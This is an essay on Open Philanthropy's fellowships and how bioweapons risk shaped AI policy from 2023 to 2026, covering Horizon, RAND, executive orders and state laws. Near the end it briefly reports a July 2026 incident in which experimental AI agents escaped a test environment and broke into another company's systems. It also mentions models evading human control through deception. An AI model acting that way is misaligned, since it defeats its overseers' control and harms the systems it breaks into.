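Max Katz, an astrophysicist, left the chip company Nvidia to advise Senator Martin Heinrich. Jess Rogers, a lawyer who specialized in weapons treaties, went to the Pentagon's policy office. Four of the 15 joined organizations that Open Philanthropy already supported, with two going to the Johns Hopkins center, one to NTI and one to CSET. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins center, was an ELBI fellow in the same year. Shayna Korol, the fellow at NTI, co-authored Yassif's 2023 paper there on catastrophic biological risks.

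Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the cost of this class at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, nearly six times ELBI's cost per fellow. Most of the difference is pay. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* lists standard stipends for the second round of $70,000 for junior fellows and $105,000 for the rest, plus $15,000 a year for health care.

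Remco Zwetsloot got the idea for the fellowship at CSET, which he had helped launch. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had met many people there who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, so employers often hired policy people and taught them the basics of AI. He had few programmes to recommend to the technical applicants. Open Philanthropy agreed to host a trial because he had no charity of his own. After one round he set up Horizon as a separate organization, which took over the fellowship.

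### What the two fellowships share

| Feature | ELBI | Technology Policy Fellowship and Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People already working in or near biosecurity | People with relevant expertise, often new to policy |
| Commitment | Part-time for a year, alongside a job | Full-time for six months to two years |
| Who pays the salary | The fellow's employer | The fellowship or its funder, directly or through a host |
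| Eligibility | Nearly all countries since 2022 | People who can already work in the United States |
| What fellows gain | Contacts and wider knowledge | A policy job, and help in finding the next one |

The funder supported both programmes because it thought a shortage of capable people was holding back work on catastrophic risks. In 2016 it wanted biosecurity specialists from separate disciplines to know one another, and in 2021 it wanted "translators" who could move between research and policy.

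The new fellowship's method differed from ELBI's, and Open Philanthropy took it from other programmes. Open Philanthropy's 2021 documents list five comparable programmes, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science's (AAAS) policy fellowships, TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellowship. ELBI is not on the list, although Open Philanthropy had funded it for almost five years. When asked in its *AMA* how the new fellowship would differ from TechCongress and AAAS, Open Philanthropy replied that participants would have a very similar experience. The main difference was a preference for fellows who shared the funder's interest in the long-term effects of a few technologies.

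ELBI was probably unsuitable as a model in any case, because it brings together members of an existing profession, and AI policy hardly had one in 2021. In the new fellowship's first class, four of the five biosecurity fellows had already worked on health policy, biodefence or weapons control, so for them it was mostly a move between institutions. Several of the AI fellows came from companies or doctoral programmes, and Open Philanthropy had to train people for AI policy.

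This programme combined the two fields under the label "emerging technology", which belongs to neither health security nor national security. The wording varied with the audience. The application page referred to the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, while the post on the Effective Altruism Forum used the phrase "longtermism-motivated work" and asked for "sufficient alignment" with the funder's longtermist priorities.

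### The Politico report of October 2023

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, while Congress was considering how to regulate AI. According to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, it was part of a series by the reporter Brendan Bordelon investigating organizations tied to AI safety and effective altruism.

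Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through Horizon. Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees. The 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

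Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licences would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder had a policy interest, and described the fellowship as the AI industry placing its own staff in Congress. Politico supported this by reporting that the funder, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, that its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for full disclosure of who was paying.

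Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that his organization had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the programme. Both pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also pay for congressional fellows. Levine denied any financial motive and said that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

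The reply about screening is the weakest. Politico had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it did not expect any particular worldview. The 2021 forum post went further, listing alignment with the funder's longtermist priorities first among the qualities that selectors would "largely" look for. People can care about the long-term effects of AI without believing that it will cause a catastrophe, and Horizon may have changed the criteria when it became independent. Although consultants seem to have done the selecting, Open Philanthropy published the criteria, and anyone reading them in 2021 would have concluded that sharing its priorities helped.

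However, the people it selected do not look like a bloc. In the first class, Michael Yang went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on fairness in government technology, and Krystal Jackson had worked on AI bias at the Census Bureau. Both topics concern the present-day harms that Raji wanted Congress to address.

Politico also had little evidence that fellows had changed any legislation. Photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI, and an Open Philanthropy page said congressional fellows would help draft laws, as such fellows commonly do. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow, while Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. It was also unclear whether the industry wanted licences. OpenAI's chief executive had called for them, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked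 "like picking winners".

The charge of secrecy was partly unfair. Fortune (2023) used the word "covertly" when it repeated the story, but Politico had drawn on Horizon's own website, and Good Ventures had published the first fellows' names and hosts. Skaggs's request was still reasonable, because Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since its first grant.

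### Why the biosecurity fellows drew less criticism

ELBI gave critics little to object to, because its fellows draw their salaries from their own employers and do not join a senator's staff. The Pentagon also funded the programme before any private donor did.

That explanation does not cover Horizon's biosecurity fellows, whom the same non-profit paid in the same way. Politico mentioned the one in Young's office because it considered biosecurity closely related to AI, and none of the critics it cited objected to the biosecurity work itself. The fellows' subject must therefore account for some of the difference in criticism.

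Open Philanthropy's founders and staff had ties to AI companies that Congress was considering regulating, but nothing in the Politico report suggested similar ties to drug companies. Raji and others also believed that work on extreme AI risks displaced work on current ones. Domestic biosecurity work has less of this conflict, because an expert in pandemics is also useful in ordinary outbreaks. When the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* asked Zwetsloot for highlights of the first year, he chose a fellow who had helped run the federal programme of free COVID-19 tests and masks, work whose value was clear even to people who had never thought about human extinction.

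Press and political attention probably mattered too. Politico's reporter covered the technology industry's lobbying, and Congress was fighting over AI that autumn. Biosecurity had already attracted suspicion over Event 201, but the suspicion was about the exercise and its famous guests, not the training of officials.

### Growth and new attacks, 2024 to 2026

Horizon kept growing after the Politico report, and its annual intake has now overtaken ELBI's.

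| Class | ELBI | Technology Policy Fellowship, then Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 15 |
| 2025 | 31 | 27 |
| 2026 | 25 | 35 |

The 2025 figures come from the center's January 2025 announcement and Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in *Senior Program Associate*, a job notice from early 2026, that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and that its 2026 cohort of 35 was its largest yet. TechCongress, one of the programmes Horizon imitated, placed 15 people in 2026, all in Congress, according to its *Where They're Serving* (2026).

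Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed on 30 August 2026. An advertisement at Rutgers University listed pay of $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, depending on experience, so Horizon now recruits senior people as well as graduates. It has also added a Career Accelerator, which gives people looking for AI policy jobs advice, introductions and up to $100,000 each (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator*, 2026). Horizon still has a biosecurity track. Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles* describes Brian O'Neil, who worked at biotechnology startups, took a master's degree in biological threats, and won a Horizon fellowship that would place him at a security think tank and then in the executive branch.

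By 2025 criticism was also coming from the right. That autumn, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attacked Horizon over controls on chip exports to China, a policy many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's own profiles, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had supported export controls, and another, at the Commerce Department, had studied whether controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it, and Banks's office did not reply.

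The two attacks are hard to reconcile, because critics in 2023 thought the fellowship served large AI companies, whereas the 2025 complaint was about a policy that costs the chipmaker Nvidia sales. Horizon answered that hosts direct all of the fellows' work and that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. The newspaper counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's partners also make it harder to portray it as one party's project. In 2026 it ran a workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that past participants have gone on to the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

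Public records only partly show who funds Horizon. According to the *Examiner*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first independent year. Zwetsloot said at the time that Horizon would need many donors and would refuse money meant to secure a particular policy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage accounts from which individual donors recommend gifts, so the filings name only the manager. That money could have come from dozens of new supporters or a few old ones, and a senator who takes on a Horizon fellow has no public way to tell which.

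## Biological weapons as an argument in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Horizon's fellowship trained AI and biosecurity specialists side by side. In 2023 the two subjects also came together in the argument that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon. Specialists call this danger biological uplift, meaning the extra ability to do harmful biological work that a person gains from an AI system, beyond what existing sources provide. The argument suited Washington because officials only had to believe that a chatbot could instruct a terrorist, not that machines could escape human control, and because the government already had agencies, laws and experts for bioterrorism.

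Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and was by then head of the RAND Corporation, was well placed to make the case because he had worked in both biosecurity and technology policy. In 2023 he told the House intelligence committee about two threats, advances in synthetic biology and AI, according to RAND.

### Seven gifts to RAND

RAND does most of its research for governments. Open Philanthropy had funded it before Matheny arrived in 2022, but the later payments were, unusually, gifts for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He then assigned each one to particular programmes.

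| Date | Amount | Use that Matheny chose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund |
| 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
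| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a China research center, a research fund |
| **Total** | **$46 million** | |

Open Philanthropy said it made the first gift because it thought well of Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives the date of the third, and the two smallest appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The size of the biosecurity gift is less certain. Open Philanthropy lists it at $14 million, but Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) reported it as $10 million and dated it to May 2023. Open Philanthropy may have added to it later, as it did with the Johns Hopkins renewal.

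Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's work on AI governance, recommended the first gift, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its work on biosecurity, recommended the $14 million. Both programmes had also funded CSET, but biosecurity supplied about 3 per cent of that money, compared with 30 per cent of the RAND gifts. RAND depended much less on Open Philanthropy than CSET did. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and says that RAND's research is free of bias whoever pays for it.

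Some of the money supported the Meselson Center, a small group at RAND that works on biological threats and emerging technologies. Its director, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat for *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the center had studied detection systems that don't target a particular pathogen, the screening of DNA orders, and AI in biology. Nevo also co-wrote a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. He thought it plausible that within two years malicious actors could misuse AI models to develop biological weapons.

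### The executive order of October 2023

The argument reached federal policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Its main demand fell on companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The definition gives three examples:

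- making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyber attacks;
- evading human control through deception.

These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing guidance, the reports had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons.

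Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of danger. It covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order did not include a reason for the lower limit. Presumably a specialized model can become dangerous in its own field with far less training because it doesn't have to learn about everything else. The lower limit has the drawback of also covering tools for designing vaccines.

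A separate part of the order dealt with AI and weapons of mass destruction, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate the danger and recommend rules. The Pentagon had to commission a National Academies study that covered, among other subjects, models trained on the government's own pathogen data. The White House science office had to write a framework under which companies that make DNA to order would check both the sequence and the customer. Agencies that fund life sciences research would then require their grantees to buy DNA only from companies that followed the framework. This requirement needed no new law because it was a condition of funding, but it did not apply to laboratories that took no federal money.

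The table shows how the order treated the three dangers in its definition.

| Danger | In the definition | In the tests companies had to report | Separate work for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Risk assessment, National Academies study, DNA screening |
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Infrastructure reviews, checks on foreign cloud customers, defensive pilot projects |
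| Evasion of human control | Yes | Partly, as self-replication | None specific to it |

Loss of control therefore entered federal policy together with biological weapons, but almost all the specific tasks concerned misuse by people.

### Who wrote it

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had been closely involved in the order. According to VentureBeat's summary of the report, RAND's researchers were key influences on the order's requirements, and RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had worked together at the White House before joining RAND.

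Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the report the following September. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that it included "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

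Nevo told VentureBeat that he and his center had not been directly involved in the order or known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced other parts of it. He pointed out that the rules on model weights were already in voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House months earlier. He objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone" because RAND had advised policymakers for decades.

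Both accounts can be true, because Alstott and others could have been involved in the order without one small center knowing about it. The match between Alstott's testimony and the order is good evidence that the White House agreed with RAND, but weaker evidence that RAND persuaded it, since earlier commitments show that officials already had similar plans. The funding is weak evidence either way. Open Philanthropy's largest AI gift came in the same month as the order, probably too late to pay for advice that went into it.

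A stronger criticism is that officials were hearing from a narrow group. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists two other witnesses on the day Alstott testified, Dewey Murdick of CSET and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. All three witnesses' institutions had received Open Philanthropy grants, but senators could reasonably have thought the three opinions were independent.

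Cruz's own case was mostly about speech. He described the order as a plan to decide what Americans could see and share, which is a poor description of its provisions on bioweapons tests and DNA orders. He also called Matheny a current member of the trust that helps choose the board of the AI company Anthropic, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. But there was a conflict of interest when the order was written, because Matheny led an organization advising on rules for AI developers and also had a role in overseeing one.

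### What the biosecurity centers contributed

The health-security organizations took up AI at about the same time. Nine days after Biden signed the order, Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center told a Senate health subcommittee that AI could bring earlier diagnosis, faster vaccine development and better disease surveillance. A year later he and colleagues, including Jassi Pannu, argued in the journal *Science* that governments should require developers to test the most advanced biological models for dangerous capabilities. In October 2023, NTI published a report on AI and the life sciences, co-written by Jaime Yassif, that proposed an international forum to develop safeguards.

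These groups had already wanted much of what they asked for in AI policy. The Global Health Security Index had found in 2019 that no country required companies to screen DNA orders. In February 2023, the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* (2023) argued for screening because the cost of synthetic biology was falling. That May, Yassif co-wrote a report on desktop machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. Service (2023), in *Benchtop DNA printers are coming soon*, reported her warning that these machines could undermine the existing voluntary screening. AI made the old proposal for screening more urgent. It was also a practical request for people worried about AI, since even excellent instructions are of little use to an attacker who can't obtain the materials.

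RAND also joined this effort with *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Epstein, Webster and colleagues, 2024), which recommended comprehensive screening policies. In an April 2024 letter, members of Congress warned that someone could build a pathogen from digital information and a DNA order (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024). Among other sources, they cited a RAND study that had found no measurable effect from AI. The letter's case for screening doesn't depend on AI, so any mistake in citing the study did little damage.

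Some experts rejected restrictions on DNA synthesis altogether. In *Written Comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*, Carlson (2024) called the belief that such restrictions improve security a "reemergent hallucination". He argued that the technology is cheap and widely distributed, so restrictions create perverse incentives that make everyone less safe. His objection is strong against a ban or a licence that drives buyers elsewhere, but weaker against screening that ordinary customers barely notice and many companies already do voluntarily.

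### Does AI provide uplift?

Much of the early evidence came from demonstrations in which researchers, or volunteers working with them, questioned language models about dangerous pathogens and reported that the answers were useful. People who wanted limits on open models cited the resulting papers. Anybody can download an open model's weights, so its developer cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

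Defenders of open models made two objections to the papers in 2023. The first was that the papers lacked an internet-only baseline, a comparison group that did the same work with a search engine and no AI. Without one, a demonstration can show that a model supplies information, which it may have learned from public sources, but it cannot measure uplift, the help a model adds beyond a search engine. The second was that the papers shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which had worried about engineered pathogens and advanced AI for years before the research.

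RAND was already working on the missing comparison between planning an attack with only the internet and planning one with a language model as well. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers and write plans under one condition or the other. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, much more than in a typical demonstration. Experts then scored how biologically and operationally feasible each plan was.

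RAND reported in its summary that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". According to AI CERTs, a training company, teams with AI scored an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than teams without it, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Teams using one of the two models wrote slightly better plans, while teams using the other wrote slightly worse ones. According to DailyAI, no team produced a workable plan, though Mouton warned that future models might close the knowledge gap that stopped them.

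The study had few teams, and the results depended a good deal on who was in each one. Mouton and colleagues wanted to repeat it with more researchers and more models. Even so, it changed what some believers in the risk were willing to say. The Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* publicized the negative result partly because its author had earlier passed on claims to the contrary.

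Planning is only part of the problem, since laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. A randomized trial published in February 2026 assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, which was the trial's main measure.

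This trial is the best evidence so far that AI did not turn beginners into capable laboratory workers, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, there would have been about ten successes against five on average, a difference that would usually not be statistically significant in a study of this size. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks, though not by a clear margin. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

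AI companies have meanwhile acted as if uplift were close. Berger and Oehlsen noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in February 2025 that their models were approaching the companies' thresholds for help with biological weapons. That May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of its thresholds, and OpenAI took a similar precaution in July. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

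These decisions are consistent with the trial, which tested novices and so cannot represent the skilled groups with money that Anthropic was describing. And a company that waits for proof of danger will have released the model by the time the proof arrives. But the companies set their own thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results, so the decisions are evidence of caution more than measurements of danger.

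Specialized biological tools may matter more than chatbots for skilled users, and they have fewer safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, only 3 per cent of these tools had any safety measures in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put 13 tools in their highest-risk category, eight of which were open-source. Transformer still described the evidence on the size of the threat as mixed.

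Berger and Oehlsen partly answered the complaint about a shared funder by pointing out that Open Philanthropy had funded both RAND and the group behind a paper that found AI could help people with little laboratory training. A funder that wanted only alarming results would not have paid for RAND's. However, Open Philanthropy had still chosen the question that researchers would spend years on. Even a study that finds no uplift keeps officials thinking about bioweapons, and researchers who thought labour markets or surveillance mattered more had no comparable funder in the same offices.

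The Commerce Department studied open models, as the order required, and in July 2024 advised monitoring their risks but not restricting them for now.

### What survived the change of administration

President Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The repeal ended companies' duty to report on their most powerful models. Three days later, Trump signed his own order, which called for an AI action plan within 180 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House adviser on AI, helped lead the work.

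The biological provisions fared better. The Trump administration had called its predecessor's safety rules a burden, but it kept the DNA provision almost intact. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders and checked customers. It also wanted suppliers to share information about suspicious buyers, and government experts to test advanced models for national-security risks, including biological ones.

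Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) found that there was still no universal screening requirement for synthetic DNA orders in early 2026, although both administrations and members of both parties had said they wanted one. Experts estimated that companies filled a fifth of orders without screening.

The institutions that tested AI models survived under new names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, rather than bias or freedom of speech. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the risks it would examine included biosecurity and cybersecurity. In both countries the word "safety" had come to suggest regulation of speech, while work on weapons remained politically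 acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI newsletter is widely read, later wrote in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* that the key to success is often to "call the whole operation something else".

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have regulated developers more directly. It would have required those building the largest models to test them, to be able to shut them down, and to answer in court for certain failures. Its list of critical harms began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, and also included cyber attacks on infrastructure and serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.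 The federal order had addressed that problem for biology by setting a lower computing-power threshold for biological models.

Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The qualifying causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model evading its developer's control. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Berger and Oehlsen named it among the proposals they found valuable. It covered nearly the same harms as the earlier bill but mainly required companies to disclose information.

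### Misuse, loss of control and industry opposition

People who feared loss of control could hope that officials would learn to test models for bioweapons risk and then test for other dangers. Berger and Oehlsen treat bioweapons and loss of control as separate risks, but the same evaluators often examine both. The biological argument helped in the limited sense that the British institute continued to study loss of control after its change of name, and Senate Bill 53 put that risk into law.

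Before mid-2026, the biological weapons argument mostly confined federal attention to misuse. The bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, another proposal that Berger and Oehlsen mention, dealt with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Officials could adopt the whole programme without asking whether a model might act against its own developer. This is partly because the argument draws its strength from a familiar threat, a terrorist who now has a chatbot. The natural remedy is to keep the chatbot away from the terrorist, which does not address a system that misbehaves by itself.

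Federal attention next moved to cybersecurity, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. In May, according to the advocacy group Encode AI, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that a planned executive order might set out a process for future models, so that companies would release them after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison came from public health, the field that had shaped the biosecurity grants. It immediately became a liability, as opponents adopted "FDA for AI" as their name for the regulation they wanted to prevent.

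Transformer's *Why the executive order debacle matters* reports that Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May under which companies could voluntarily give the government 90 days to test new models for dangerous capabilities. He cancelled about three hours beforehand, saying the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly complained to him. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI.

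Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) still described it as his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and that the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models the process covers. The law firm Jones Walker observed that the cut was to the provision that was most demanding for industry. The order also forbids any licensing scheme, as Sacks stressed in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. The White House science office said the order concerned cyber models rather than every new model.

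This was still a move towards caution compared with the repeal of January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets it that way, together with a national-security memorandum issued four days later. But biological weapons had no obvious place in the new testing process. The argument about them had brought AI into security policy in 2023, but it was now one item on a list, behind a threat that companies were already experiencing.

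Industry opposition explains much of why some measures survived and others did not. AI companies rarely objected to the screening of DNA orders, which costs them nothing. Many DNA companies already pay to screen, and Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a uniform standard would support innovation. The measures that failed or were weakened placed duties on AI developers: the reporting rules of 2023, Senate Bill 1047 and the 90-day test period. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen described "a new and well-financed opposition" to AI safety efforts. By 2026 it included Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies were not united, since Anthropic supported Senate Bill 53 and, according to Transformer, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted clear federal rules on testing.

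Congress took up the risk of losing control of AI after an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, saying the danger was "no longer theoretical". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced another bill on the most advanced models the same day. About 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

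The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by a student newspaper hostile to effective altruism, also revived the old charge about a shared funder. It traced financial ties and friendships between the groups that organized the letter and effective altruist donors. Some of these ties are real, and they probably help explain how quickly the letter appeared. They can't explain the break-in, which OpenAI itself disclosed.

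The new proposals rely less on biology. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes measures for the risk that AI systems will automate AI research. Each measure must have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger never arrives, which applies the co-benefits argument to AI. RAND has also widened its interests. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argued that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster and war during its race with China, instead of assuming that the first country to build human-level AI will win everything. Their concern is closer to Richard Danzig's warning about superiority than to the bioweapons studies RAND published two years before. Funders still link biology and AI, however. In *Philanthropy Must Bridge AI Governance Gap Between Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), the Hewlett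 Foundation announced $10 million for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, with RAND and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio among the recipients.

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord, promising strong internal controls and outside review. Mowshowitz considered it real progress, but he also saw signs that Congress would try again after the November elections to suspend the states' power to regulate AI. Such a law could override Senate Bill 53, one of the few American statutes that explicitly require AI developers to plan for both biological weapons and loss of control.
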